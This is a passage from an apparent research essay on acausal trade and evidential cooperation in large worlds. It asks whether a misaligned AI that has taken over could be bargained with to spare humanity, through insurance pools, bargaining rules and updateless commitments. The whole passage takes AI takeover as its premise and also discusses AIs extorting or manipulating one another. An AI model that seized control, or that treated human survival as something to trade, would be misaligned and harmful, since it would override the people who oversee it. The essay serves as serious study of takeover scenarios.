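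If such priorities took all but a thousandth of the rescue budget, each lost world in the 1 per cent case would get about one part in 100 billion. That is a twentieth of the share that Ord estimates an AI would lose by delaying a year, though still within Christiano's range. Greenblatt came to agree that kindness was more likely than trade or insurance to secure human survival. This partly concedes Soares's point, but the resources would be just as useful to the humans who received them.

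Soares also questioned whether aliens would bargain for what humans want. For instance, they might give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, and many humans might not survive having their wishes granted. Ideally the aliens would work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, but creatures very unlike us might do this badly or not think to try.

Matolcsi's request that the AI leave people alive and free on Earth is much simpler, and an alien could make it without a theory of human happiness. Soares's objection is stronger against deals that give humans more than bare survival, since someone would then have to decide what to do with the extra resources.

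### How far alien values overlap with human ones

Aliens who had never heard of humans might still promote some human values because they shared them. One LessWrong commenter argued that this would make the whole multiverse more like what humans want. In this view, most superintelligences come from civilisations of social organisms. Natural selection gives such organisms similar instincts, such as cooperating at first and then repaying others in kind, and they base their moral systems on these instincts. Some of their AIs are aligned and share their values. The misaligned ones could want almost anything, so their goals cancel out. Trade would then favour the values that social species have in common, and even a misaligned AI would partly adopt them as its side of the bargain.

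Arbitrary goals spread the AIs' resources thinly, but they don't generally cancel out. Two goals cancel only if one party wants to bring about what the other wants to prevent, and an AI that wants staples objects to paperclips only because they use up metal. If misaligned AIs control 99 per cent of all resources and divide evenly into a million different goals, each goal has about a millionth of all resources behind it. If social species control the other 1 per cent and agree on one goal, that goal has about 10,000 times the backing of any other. How much they could get for it would depend on the rule for dividing resources.

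Another commenter replied that no multiverse we might live in constrains morality this much. This critic expected trade to be chaotic, with local bubbles of shared morality, and argued that aligned and misaligned systems would have equal weight because both would be infinite. The argument from infinity isn't persuasive, since a measure can give two infinite groups different weights. Whether social species agree is partly an empirical question. The first commenter suggested that an aligned superintelligence could simulate many civilisations to see what their AIs wanted, and the critic accepted that this would test at least some of the disagreement.

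Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a good reason for doubt, though its argument is about humans. People today agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of them, they may disagree sharply about what to do next. For example, a life designed for the most intense pleasure might contain hardly any preferences, and someone who thinks what matters is satisfying preferences would find little to admire in it. Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who leave the same spot and go ten metres in any direction are still near each other, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart.

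If that can happen within one species, similar social instincts are weak evidence that aliens would want the same future as humans. Cooperation is useful to nearly any creature that lives in groups, whatever it ultimately values. The overlap is probably greatest for modest things, such as an AI not exterminating its creators, and least for how to use the resources of a whole galaxy.

### Goods that many parties value

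Even if bargainers' values overlap only slightly, they could devote a great deal of their resources to what they all value. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, so without an agreement they all choose simulations. If they all agree to make consensium instead, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off.

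With shared goods, each person would usually prefer to let the others contribute. Evidential cooperation in large worlds avoids this problem, because an agent that keeps its resources for itself gets evidence that similar agents everywhere are doing the same. Forethought measures the advantage of contributing as the number of correlated agents who share the common value, divided by the number who share the agent's private one. Strictly, each agent should be weighted by how closely its decision correlates with the first agent's. Forethought suggests that a dollar moved to the common good might bring in more than 10^30 dollars of contributions, although its authors disagree about the size of the effect.

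Rescuing species that have lost control of their AI could be a good of this kind. Suppose a million correlated civilisations each care about such rescues a thousandth as much as they care about their own projects. Each would then have the same thousandfold reason to contribute, at least until everyone was safe. This is the best answer to Soares's doubt about spending on strangers, because it doesn't require aliens to be very kind.

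The argument has weak points, which Forethought mostly acknowledges. Many people today seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, and don't give more when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar. Civilisations that behaved like this wouldn't respond to the multiplier. Parties also need a shared goal to have something to fund together, and that goal might be worthless or bad by human standards, such as leaving vast regions of space untouched or punishing wrongdoers excessively.

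For humans, the effect depends on which of their values other parties share. If many species value happy minds, many will contribute resources to creating them alongside humans. Other parties will contribute to specifically human music or family life only if they happen to like it. Forethought notes that civilisations able to cooperate in this way might mostly value survival, growth and knowledge. Humans could therefore benefit from the shared interest in survival but get little else they care about.

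### Competition for influence elsewhere

Misaligned AIs may also compete with humans as buyers. Wei Dai worries that distant parties could manipulate or take over some AIs elsewhere in the multiverse by acausal means. The AI in Matolcsi's stricter test, which gives up power to improve its chance of surviving, might be one of these vulnerable AIs. If humans lose control of their world, they lose the resources they could have used to influence such AIs, and a rival with worse values gains those resources.

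In reply, another participant thought it unlikely that more than 5 per cent of usable resources would change hands through extortion. The participant guessed that ordinary gains from trade would be larger, perhaps 10 per cent of the value of our universe, but was wildly uncertain about both figures. If 5 per cent of all resources were open to manipulation, and humans and misaligned AIs captured them in proportion to their measure, a success rate of 10 per cent would raise humans' total from 10 to 10.5 per cent. Misaligned AIs would take the rest of the 5 per cent.

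Wei Dai's larger worry was that our universe is such a small part of the multiverse that most of the good or harm a civilisation does may come from its influence elsewhere. An aligned civilisation would probably improve the multiverse, while a misaligned AI would probably make it worse. The reply was that being small reduces what a civilisation can offer others by as much as it reduces the value of its own territory. A civilisation with a millionth of all resources usually can't persuade others to do much more than a millionth's worth in return. It could have more influence only if the others cared much more than it did about what happened in its territory.

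The participant thought it reasonably likely that most of the value comes from trade between parties who weight universes differently. Such trade would help humans even in some worlds lost to a misaligned AI, because parties with similar values could buy things there that humans would also want. The participant guessed that trade might account for half the value of a world under a misaligned AI. Wei Dai's best guess was that a misaligned AI's control of the universe would be worse than nothing, partly because Wei Dai gives some weight to ethical views that prioritize preventing suffering.

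## How resources would be divided among many value systems

The acceptance condition sets the minimum an AI would accept for sparing its humans, but both sides could still gain if the AI received much more. In the earlier planet trade, with a million planets on each side and square-root returns for the humans, the AI gains if it receives more than one planet, and humans gain if they give fewer than 1,999. At 1,999, humans lose as much value in the won world as their first planet adds in the lost one. The terms of the trade don't determine the amount between those limits. When many value systems bargain at once, what humans get depends on the rule for dividing the gains.

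### Cooperation between similar reasoners

Most of the work on such rules concerns evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), where each agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar reasoners choose. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld 2017) introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality. It starts from a game, adapted from Hofstadter, in which twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between adding $2 to every other player's winnings and adding $5 to their own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking the $5. But if everyone takes it, they get $5 each, while if everyone gives the $2, they get $38 each. Hofstadter's argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma also applies to this game.

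Oesterheld argues that civilisations across a multiverse are playing a similar game if they care about what happens in one another's worlds. They don't have to simulate particular partners. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats ECL as the special case of acausal trade in which similarity between reasoners replaces mutual simulation. He thinks humans might be able to take part in ECL, whereas trade by simulation is probably feasible only for superhuman AIs.

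Suppose that many agents make perfectly correlated choices, and that each can produce either 10 units of value for its own goal or 11 for the goal of another agent picked at random. Each gets 10 if they all pursue their own goals, but can expect 11 if they all help another agent. Oesterheld calculates that an agent in this position should give its own goal no priority. The agent it helps need not be able to help it in return, because A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A.

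Oesterheld acknowledges that perfect symmetry is unrealistic. If one party controls a galaxy and another a single planet, they face different choices, and it is hard to infer either one's decision from the other's. He proposes that all parties adopt the same objective and pursue it with whatever resources they have.

### One objective for everybody

Suppose the parties want a single compromise objective that never ranks one outcome below another when every party likes the first at least as much. A theorem that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi shows that any such objective is a weighted sum of the parties' utilities.

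The parties also need to use the same weights. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser each count their own goal double. Each will refuse to give up one unit of its own goal for 1.5 units of the other's. If both had accepted, each would have ended up half a unit ahead. Treutlein proves that, when the available trade-offs vary smoothly, parties with different weights always miss some gains of this kind.

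Neither step determines what the weights should be. Giving every party a weight of one doesn't work, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Multiplying an agent's utility function by 100 changes none of its choices, but makes its preferences count a hundred times as much in the sum. Every function could be rescaled to run from zero to one, but Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who compromised with a beggar on those terms would spend half their fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little in return, so the millionaire would have no reason to agree.

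Another method scales the utility functions so that each has the same variance across the possible outcomes. Oesterheld considers this promising because, under certain assumptions, it gives every party the same voting power. Treutlein rejects it because it can leave a party worse off than they would be without a deal. In his counterexample, the sum of the scaled functions is highest when one player gives up one unit so that the other gains three, and gets nothing in return.

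Oesterheld proposes choosing weights that give every party the same expected gain from the compromise. He then suggests a change that matters a great deal to humans, making each value system's gain proportional to the resources it puts in. Otherwise, an agent that knew another with the same goal had already joined might gain nothing more by joining too. In 2018, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing suffering, published *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which similarly recommends weights that give everyone the same expected gains, "perhaps relative to the agents' power". Neither work settles whether to make that adjustment, or exactly how to measure power.

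### What a weight buys

The weights alone don't determine how many planets each party gets, as the earlier example of a 1 per cent weight showed. If every planet serves any goal equally well and all the parties have logarithmic returns, the value of one more planet to a party is inversely proportional to the number it already has. The weighted sum is then highest when the ratio of weight to planets is the same for every party, so each party gets planets in proportion to its weight. With square-root returns, each gets planets in proportion to the square of its weight. With linear returns, the party with the largest weight gets every planet.

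| Weights | Humans' share, linear returns | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans 1 per cent, one rival 99 per cent | Nothing | About 0.01 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Humans 5 per cent, 95 rivals with 1 per cent each | Everything | About 21 per cent | 5 per cent |

A value system with 5 per cent of the weight could therefore receive anywhere from none to all of the multiverse's resources, depending on the shape of the parties' values and how the rest of the weight is spread.

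In the trade over human survival, only the AI has linear returns. The share that humans get for a given weight depends on the units in which the AI measures its value. Suppose that humans have logarithmic returns and a weight of 1 per cent. If the AI measures its value in whole worlds, humans get about 1 per cent of the planets. If it uses thousandths of a world, its numbers are a thousand times larger and humans get about 0.001 per cent.

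The 95 rivals in the table would never accept the linear result, since each would hand over all its resources and get nothing. Oesterheld found the same problem in an example with cake. Three players own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake, their utilities are linear, and they differ in how much they like each flavour. Many ways of sharing the cake would make all three better off. But whatever the weights, unless two players' weighted utilities tie exactly, maximising the weighted sum gives all the vanilla to one player and all the strawberry to one player, so somebody gets no cake. If there is a tie, the sum is equally high however those two share the cake, so maximising it doesn't determine how they should split it.

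### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to choose the outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards, if anyone needs them. His preferred method is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It starts from the no-deal outcome, which is what each party would get without an agreement. If party *i* would get *d*ᵢ without a deal and *u*ᵢ with one, the parties choose the possible outcome with the largest product of gains:

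(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ)

The units no longer matter, because multiplying one party's utility by 100 multiplies every product by 100, and the same outcome still has the largest. The rule also excludes any outcome that makes a party worse off than no deal.

Treutlein illustrates this with Alice, who has 10 units of resources, and Bob, who has 5. They live in separate worlds and care about what happens in both. Alice's returns are linear, while Bob's diminish within each world, rising with the square root of the amount spent there. Without a deal, each spends everything on their own goal. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's. The total spent on Bob's goal falls from 5 units to 3.7, but Bob is 22 per cent better off because 1.85 units in each of two worlds do him more good than 5 in one. Alice is 13 per cent better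 off. Bob is much like humans who want to survive in every world but don't need much in any of them.

One rival to Nash's solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party a gain in proportion to the most it could have gained. Agents who can't communicate need a Schelling point, a choice that stands out enough for each to expect the others to make it. Treutlein thinks distant bargainers are more likely to settle on Nash's solution, because it is simple and follows from several sets of plausible axioms. Part of his evidence is that Google Scholar searches turned up more than ten times as many papers on how Nash's solution could arise from actual bargaining as on how the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution could. He admits that Nash's fame and the earlier publication of his solution may explain some of this difference.

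The no-deal outcome is harder to settle, because a party can improve its terms by threatening to do something worse than the obvious default of pursuing its own goal and ignoring the rest. In one of Treutlein's examples, two players would get three units each without cooperating, but one can threaten to give up a unit to reduce the other's payoff by six. If the threat counts as the no-deal outcome, Nash's solution gives the threatened player only 2.5 units, less than the three it would have had without bargaining. Treutlein suspects that threats matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, since nobody actually makes one, but he leaves the question open.

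### Equal splitting and splitting by measure

If the parties can pass gains to one another freely, as people can with money, Nash's product is largest when everyone gains the same amount. Two parties dividing 10 points get a product of 25 if they take five each and 24 if they take four and six. A weighted version raises each party's gain to an exponent before multiplying. If each exponent is the party's measure, the parties gain in proportion to their measures.

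Suppose all resources are worth 100 points before trade, and humans hold 5 of them. If trade adds 10 points, the total is 110.

| Rule | Humans' gain | Humans' share of the 110 points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal splitting with one other party | 5 points | 9.1 per cent |
| Equal splitting with 19 others | 0.5 points | 5 per cent |
| Equal splitting with a million others | About 0.00001 points | 4.5 per cent |
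| Splitting by measure, with any number of others | 0.5 points | 5 per cent |

Humans' contribution to the bargain and the total gain are the same in every row. Under equal splitting, humans' gain varies by a factor of 500,000 depending on the number of other value systems. Splitting by measure always leaves humans with the share they started with.

The more rarely alignment succeeds, the better equal splitting is for humans compared with splitting by measure. If humans held only a millionth of all resources, splitting equally with one other party would give them five percentage points, 50,000 times what they had before. Splitting by measure would give them 0.00001 percentage points. Someone who expects alignment to succeed very rarely should therefore hope for equal splitting and few parties.

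When returns diminish, even a rule weighted by measure doesn't give gains in exact proportion to measure. Treutlein considers two value systems with square-root returns, one three times as common as the other. When the Nash product is weighted by how common each is, the common one gains 23 per cent and the rare one 56 per cent. The rare value system's share of resources falls from 25 per cent to about 15 per cent, but it gets those resources in every world instead of only its own.

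*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Cotton-Barratt and Greaves 2023) applies bargaining theory to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. It treats the theories as separate people bargaining with one another. The person's confidence in each theory serves as its bargaining power, much as measure does in multiverse-wide bargaining. The outcome can depend on whether the theories bargain over all decisions together or over each one separately. Humans would have good reason to prefer a single large bargain, because they could then give up planets elsewhere in exchange for something in a lost world. In a separate negotiation over that world, they would have nothing to offer.

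### Counting the parties

Splitting resources equally requires deciding what counts as one party. An AI whose goal is to make steel paperclips and an AI whose goal is to make brass ones could count as two value systems or as one. If all misaligned AIs counted as a single party, humans in the example would gain five points. If there were 2^100 different AI goals, as in the earlier objection about variety, the humans' gain, averaged over all worlds, would equal only about eight times the sunlight that falls on the Earth.

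Human values raise the same problem. If people's ideals differed enough to count as a thousand value systems among a million others, they would together gain about 0.01 points instead of the 0.00001 they would gain as one, so every party would have a reason to describe itself as many value systems.

Treutlein gives an example with three players, two of whom share a goal. Cooperation creates one unit of value to divide between that goal and the third player's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal. The unweighted Nash solution maximizes the product of the players' gains, and it gives two thirds to the shared goal because that goal's gain appears twice in the product. Treutlein thinks this is fairer, since the two players would have got a third each if their goals had been different.

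The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed weighting each type of player by its probability, which removes much of the difficulty. Splitting a type into two identical ones then changes nothing, as long as their probabilities add up to the original. In the example with freely transferable gains, steel and brass paperclips also get the same total whether they are counted together or separately. This seems a strong reason to prefer dividing resources by measure, though it only helps parties who agree on the measure.

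The example fixes the total at 10 points, but more parties could also mean larger gains. If the total grew in proportion to the number of parties, equal splitting would give humans the same amount however many joined. CLR doubts that adding parties helps in this way. Each added participant reduces the share of attention that the others get, and the gains come from shared priorities and from differences in what each party does well. Goals that many value systems share, such as Forethought's moral public goods, are an exception because all of those systems give them weight.

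### Treutlein's model

In Treutlein's full model, each player is a universe containing one civilisation. Each player's type consists of its values and its ability to further the values of others. The players share a prior probability distribution over types, and each updates it after learning its own type. With *n* players, a civilisation's expected value is what it produces for itself, plus *n* − 1 times what it expects from a typical other player. When *n* is very large, what it produces for itself hardly affects this total, and its gains depend on how likely it thinks the other types are.

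Treutlein tests this with two types that are equally common beforehand and have equal resources. The table applies his formulas for the Nash solution, with a billion units of resources in the logarithmic case.

| Chance that another player has the other goal | Resources spent on the other goal, square-root returns | Gain from trade | Resources spent on the other goal, logarithmic returns | Gain from trade |
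|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | 41 per cent | 50 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 25 per cent | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 25 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 10 per cent | 9 per cent |

With square-root returns, the gains from cooperation collapse as each side becomes more confident that most others share its goal. The researcher Stuart Armstrong called this a "double decrease" because a party that thinks its partners are rare both expects less from them and does less for them. Cooperation is much more robust with logarithmic returns.

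Treutlein uses the dependency equilibrium, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, to decide which agreements similar reasoners could keep. It is a set of beliefs about everyone's actions under which no player expects to do better by acting differently, when each treats its own action as evidence about what the others will do. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium.

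Almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium. Treutlein proves that an outcome is a dependency equilibrium if each type does at least as well as it would if every type pursued its own goal. In the earlier example, humans could gain 5 points, 0.5 points or 0.00001 points in equilibrium. The theory therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not how much each type would gain from it.

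### Leaving someone out

A stronger test is whether some of the parties would do better with their own agreement. Suppose that humans hold 5 per cent of resources and two AIs hold 47.5 per cent each. Together, the three can create gains of 10 points, and the AIs can create nine without the humans. An equal split gives each party 3.3 points, but the AIs could get 4.5 each by leaving the humans out. A split in proportion to resources gives each AI 4.75 points, so they have no reason to leave. Humans can't expect to keep more than one point, because that is all they add to the total.

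Treutlein shows that Nash's solution can give some players less than they could get by cooperating only with each other. In his example, three players have three units each without a deal, and two of them could get five each by cooperating. Nash's solution gives those two 4.33 each and the third player 5.67, although the third has little to contribute. An outcome of five, five and three is stable, but the third player gains nothing.

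He also proves that a stable outcome always exists if each party's value is a sum of contributions from separate worlds and outsiders make no threats. But that outcome may leave somebody worse off than if nobody had cooperated. *Asymmetric ECL* (Finnveden, 2023) gives a simple case. Two people can each press a button that takes $1 from themselves and $1 from a third person and gives the other button-presser $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third person loses $2. Even with the third person's help, the group can't give the first two $2 each without the third losing money.

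Humans could be in the third person's position. If agents with other value systems agreed to replace something humans happened to like with something those agents all preferred, multiverse-wide bargaining would make humans worse off, whatever rule the agents used among themselves.

Treutlein's results depend on substantial simplifications. He assumes a finite number of players who share a prior, know the structure of the game and can commit to a single decision. He excludes values that don't add up across worlds, such as a concern for average happiness, and takes the correlations between players as given. He also lets each civilisation ignore what it produces for itself, which it could not do if there were as many types as players. He presents the model as a way to identify open problems, and recommends newer work on bargaining that resists threats, including a 2022 proposal called the ROSE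 value.

### Unequal parties

Finnveden asks when parties in very different situations can make a deal. In one example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks cooperating makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Alice expects to gain if Bob sends more than $2, and Bob expects to gain if he sends less than $2.50. Finnveden suggests $2.33, which gives each an expected gain of about 17 cents.

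In a large multiverse, an agent's choice is also evidence about agents who share its goal. If a paperclip maximiser decides to make staples, other paperclip maximisers probably will too, and all their lost paperclips count as a cost. Finnveden's condition for a deal comes to

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × *L* > 1

For each side, *r* is its influence over agents with the other side's goal divided by its influence over agents with its own goal. Each side can do the other a certain amount of good per unit it gives up, and *L* is the product of these two amounts.

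Suppose that paperclip maximisers can make six staples with the resources they need for one paperclip, while staple maximisers need the same resources for either. Each agent has 10 points of influence over agents with the other goal and 20 over agents with its own. Both values of *r* are one half and *L* is six, so the product of all three is 1.5 and a deal is possible. For each paperclip that the paperclip maximisers give up, the staple maximisers must make between two and three paperclips.

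The number of agents on each side cancels out. Agents with a rare value system can still make a deal, but they can offer little in total, so they receive little in total. This is consistent with the limit that the success rate sets on how much humans can receive.

The condition can be hard to meet when influence across value systems is weak. In the planet trade at the start of this section, *L* is about 2,000, because humans value their first planet in a lost world about 2,000 times as much as one of their last in a won world. If each side had a tenth as much influence over the other side as over its own, the product would be 20 and the trade could go ahead. With a hundredth as much, the product would be 0.2, and ECL alone would not give either side enough reason to cooperate.

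In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) gives a reason to expect low values of *r*. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide advanced superintelligences either. If he is right, humans and misaligned AIs would have to rely on predicting each other, and the rules for sharing the gains from ECL would matter only to value systems whose decisions are closely correlated.

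## How learning the success rates changes the share

Civilisations may all favour a bargain before they know which of them will need rescuing, but few may still favour it once they know. Greenblatt gave a small example in the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Three planets with evolved life each have an independent 50 per cent chance of losing control to a misaligned AI. The planets have equal measure and lie in the same universe, so their civilisations can eventually meet and trade in the ordinary way. Each planet would give up to a thousandth of its future resources to avoid extinction. They form an insurance pool, in which any planet that keeps control compensates the AIs on the other planets for sparing their inhabitants. A planet that would have refused to contribute gets no help.

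### Three planets with and without a pool

Without the pool, the people on each planet have a 50 per cent chance of living. With it, they die only if all three planets lose control. The chance of that is 12.5 per cent, so their chance of living rises to 87.5 per cent.

At Matolcsi's figure of one part in 100 million for each rescue, a single winner gives up two parts in 100 million to save the other two planets. If two planets win, each gives up half a part in 100 million. Each planet was willing to give a thousandth, which is 50,000 times the most it would have to give up. The pool works only if the risks are at least partly independent, since three planets that always fail together can't rescue one another.

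Now suppose each planet can find out its own risk before it joins. Greenblatt imagines that, after some thought, every planet would learn that its risk was either 99.99999 per cent or 0.0000001 per cent. A safe planet has a one in a billion chance of needing rescue, so it has almost nothing to gain and does not join. The doomed planets can still pool with each other, but in a pool of three the chance that any survives is only about three in 10 million. If planets are equally likely to be safe or doomed, each one's overall chance of survival is back to 50 per cent. Greenblatt concludes that all of them would prefer to make the deal before working out their risk.

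Milder discoveries do much less damage to the bargain. Suppose a planet values going from certain death to certain survival at a thousandth of its resources, and values smaller reductions in risk proportionately. If its two partners still each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the pool removes three quarters of its risk. It gains by staying in as long as its own risk is above about one in 100,000. So even a planet that was 99.9 per cent sure of success should stay, because rescuing the others takes so few resources.

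### The smoker and the ten-year-old

Soares objected that competent civilisations could refine their estimates by thinking a little further, and would then leave the bargain. He compared a badly prepared civilisation to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized throat tumour. Nobody wants to share cancer insurance with him, though some people may give to his fundraiser. He could argue that everyone should help with his medical bills because they would have joined before feeling their own throats for tumours, but they would reply that they don't smoke.

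Greenblatt answered that the man could have joined at the age of ten, before he started smoking. In a closer comparison, everyone is selfish and has a one in ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. If a ten-year-old promises a millionth of that fortune in return for excellent health insurance if they don't become rich, both the child and the insurer get a very good deal. Greenblatt suggests that real children don't insure their future incomes because of irrationality, legal obstacles and adverse selection, in which people who know they are at high risk tend to be the keenest buyers.

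Ordinary insurers also deal with known differences in risk by charging riskier customers more, and Greenblatt expected riskier civilisations to face higher rates. A fair rate is easy to calculate if members contribute only when they win and somebody is always available to rescue them. A civilisation with a 35 per cent risk of takeover, Greenblatt's estimate for ours, would promise about half a part in 100 million. One with an 85 per cent risk, the figure Greenblatt attributed to Soares, would promise 5.7 parts, which is ten times as much but still a tiny share. A fair rate would take everything a civilisation won only if its chance of success fell to one in 100 million, the same limit that humans face when they bargain alone.

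The smoker comparison is therefore right about a civilisation that everybody knows is doomed, but most civilisations wouldn't be in that position while still building their AI. JamesFaville thought distant traders would value humans' offer by the chance of success before the outcome was clear, about 15 per cent on Soares's figures, rather than by 2^−75. He guessed that humanity had a 30 per cent chance of surviving misalignment to a substantial extent through some kind of insurance trade, if it didn't survive in a way that took fewer resources.

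A pool with many members can still provide little for each loser. Soares summed up Greenblatt's proposal with an example in which one member in 1,000 wins and each winner spends a millionth of its resources, which gives each loser about a billionth of a universe. If the AI wants a thousand times what it gives up, to cover distance, transaction costs and rival offers, it will spend only a trillionth of its universe on humans. This is just enough for survival at the low end of Christiano's range, and a ten-thousandth of what Matolcsi estimates a year's delay would take.

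After reading the comments, Matolcsi wrote that he would now emphasise insurance more, though he still thought most people would do better to think about the simulations. In the insurance version, young civilisations don't know how likely they are to succeed, or whether their universe is large or small compared with others. Those that succeed in a large universe rescue the rest. He also saw how this could unravel. If there is a largest size of universe and everyone knows it, civilisations in universes of that size can't expect help from bigger ones, so charity is their only reason to help others. Civilisations in the next largest universes then have nobody above them to rely on, and so on down. The most competent civilisations have a similar reason to leave. Matolcsi hoped that they had in effect joined while they were still behind a veil of ignorance. Greenblatt agreed about competence but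 doubted that the version with universe sizes would work exactly as described, since buyers would have to give more for rescues in places with more measure.

### Terms based on the average

Learning can also ruin a bargain between humans and an AI. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy, succeeding in 90 per cent of worlds, or hard, succeeding in one world in a billion. Suppose also that keeping humans alive in a world where alignment failed takes one part in 100 million of that world's resources.

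Before anyone knows whether the success rate is 90 per cent or one in a billion, the average is 45 per cent. At that average, the acceptance condition requires humans to give up 1.22 parts in 100 million of each world they win. If the parties wait for conclusive evidence, they bargain at whichever of the two rates turns out to be true.

| | If alignment is easy | If alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
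| Payment from each won world, on average terms | 1.22 parts in 100 million | 1.22 parts in 100 million |
| AIs' net result, as a share of all resources | Gain of 1 part in 100 million | Loss of 1 part in 100 million |
| Humans in lost worlds, on average terms | Live | Live |
| Payment needed once the rate is known | 0.11 parts in 100 million | Ten universes |
| Humans in lost worlds, once the rate is known | Live | Die |

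Under the average terms, AIs break even overall and humans live in every lost world. If the terms follow the evidence, humans live only if alignment is easy. Someone who doesn't know whether it is easy then has a 50 per cent chance of dying, compared with almost none under the average terms. Waiting for the evidence reduces the resources humans expect to give up by a factor of 11, but it reduces the expected number of lost worlds in which they live by the same factor.

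If alignment is hard, an AI that accepts the average terms gives up one part in 100 million and gets practically nothing in return. If the difficulty of alignment is a fact of computer science, it is the same everywhere, so there are no worlds where alignment is easy and someone could make up the loss. Only an updateless AI would keep to the deal after learning that alignment is hard.

The situation is different if both success rates occur somewhere, perhaps because half of all civilisations are competent and half aren't. Competent civilisations could then use some of their resources to promote the goals of AIs in the incompetent half. An AI with linear goals would still gain from the deal after learning which half it was in, because some civilisations would actually have resources to give. Humans in competent civilisations would have a reason to leave, since they would be giving up resources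 mostly to benefit strangers.

Problems also arise if only one side learns the rate. Suppose the winners learn that alignment is easy and cut what they give the AI to 0.11 parts, which would be enough for an AI that also knew this. An AI that has to decide before it knows the rate, and foresees this cut, expects to gain 0.05 parts and lose 0.55, so it refuses, and humans die whether alignment is easy or hard. If only the AI learns the rate, and the winners keep to the average terms, humans in easy worlds give up 11 times what they needed to and humans in hard worlds still die.

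### Weak evidence and different starting points

Only very strong evidence would end the deal. Suppose the parties run a test that is right nine times in ten, and it indicates that alignment is hard. The chance that alignment is easy falls from 50 to 10 per cent, and the average success rate falls to 9 per cent. Humans must then give up still only about ten parts in 100 million of their resources. If humans were willing to give up everything, the deal would still be possible after eight such results in a row, but not after a ninth. If they would give up no more than 1 per cent, it would fail at the seventh.

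An AI's takeover is evidence that alignment is hard, because AIs take control in nearly all worlds if alignment is hard but in only a tenth of them if it is easy. An AI that started with even odds and updated on its own takeover would put the chance that alignment is easy at one in 11. At the resulting average success rate, it would want about 11 parts in 100 million. Matolcsi hoped to get people to set aside one part in ten million for deals of this sort, which would nearly be enough.

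The average also depends on each party's prior beliefs. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that two updateless agents can have different priors, so they may disagree about which policy was best in advance. In this example, only an enormous disagreement would prevent humans from meeting the AI's terms. The AI would have to have started out giving less than one chance in 100 million to alignment being easy. With a spending limit of 1 per cent, that threshold would be about one in a million.

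### When evidence makes a deal possible

Learning the success rates can help humans if the average rate is too low. Suppose there is a one in 2 million chance that alignment succeeds in 1 per cent of worlds, and otherwise it succeeds in none. The average rate is then five in a billion. Even if the winners promised everything they had, they could cover only half of what human survival requires, so no bargain based on the average can guarantee that humans live.

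If evidence then shows that the 1 per cent rate is the true one, each winner needs to give up only 99 parts in 100 million, or about one part in a million, for humans in all the lost worlds to live. If the evidence shows that alignment never succeeds, those humans have lost nothing by waiting, because no deal was available to them.

An updateless AI can take advantage of this too, because it can still respond to evidence. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes an agent that does what a wiser version of its past self would have wanted it to commit to, and ignores only information that would weaken its bargaining position. When the average rate is 45 per cent, the policy that saves everyone is to spare humans whatever the evidence shows. When it is five in a billion, the parties can agree in advance to trade only if the 1 per cent rate turns out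 to be true.

A policy chosen in advance can use the terms based on the average, the terms that follow the evidence, or a combination of the two. The best such policy is therefore at least as good as either set of terms alone, judged by what the parties knew when they chose it. An AI may still regret it later. The same essay distinguishes the strategy that is best given an agent's uncertainty from the one that turns out to be best. An AI that spares humans in a hard world has followed the first strategy at the expense of the second.

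The benefit of evidence in this example also depends on the bargain being all-or-nothing. The parties could instead use the quantum coins that Soares described. Each AI would agree in advance to spare its humans with a probability of about one in 2 million, and each winner would give up the same one part in a million of its resources. On average, this would save humans in as many lost worlds as waiting for the evidence would. If the winners were willing to give up 1 per cent of their resources, coins would save humans in one lost world in 200, while waiting for the evidence would still save them only in the one case in 2 million where a deal was possible.

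### A fixed price and a wider spread

Learning doesn't change the expected success rate. Someone who now puts it at 45 per cent, and thinks they are equally likely to learn that it is 90 per cent or almost zero, will on average still put it at 45 per cent afterwards. This is a general rule of probability, because people who can predict that evidence will lower their estimate should lower it already.

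Learning widens the spread of possible estimates of the success rate, which matters because saving everyone takes a fixed share of resources. If that share is one part in 100 million, winners who will give up to 1 per cent of their resources can save everyone at any success rate above about one in a million. When the average estimate is comfortably above that threshold, learning can only hurt, by pushing some estimates below it so that humans die where they would have lived. When the average is below the threshold, learning can only help, by lifting some estimates above it.

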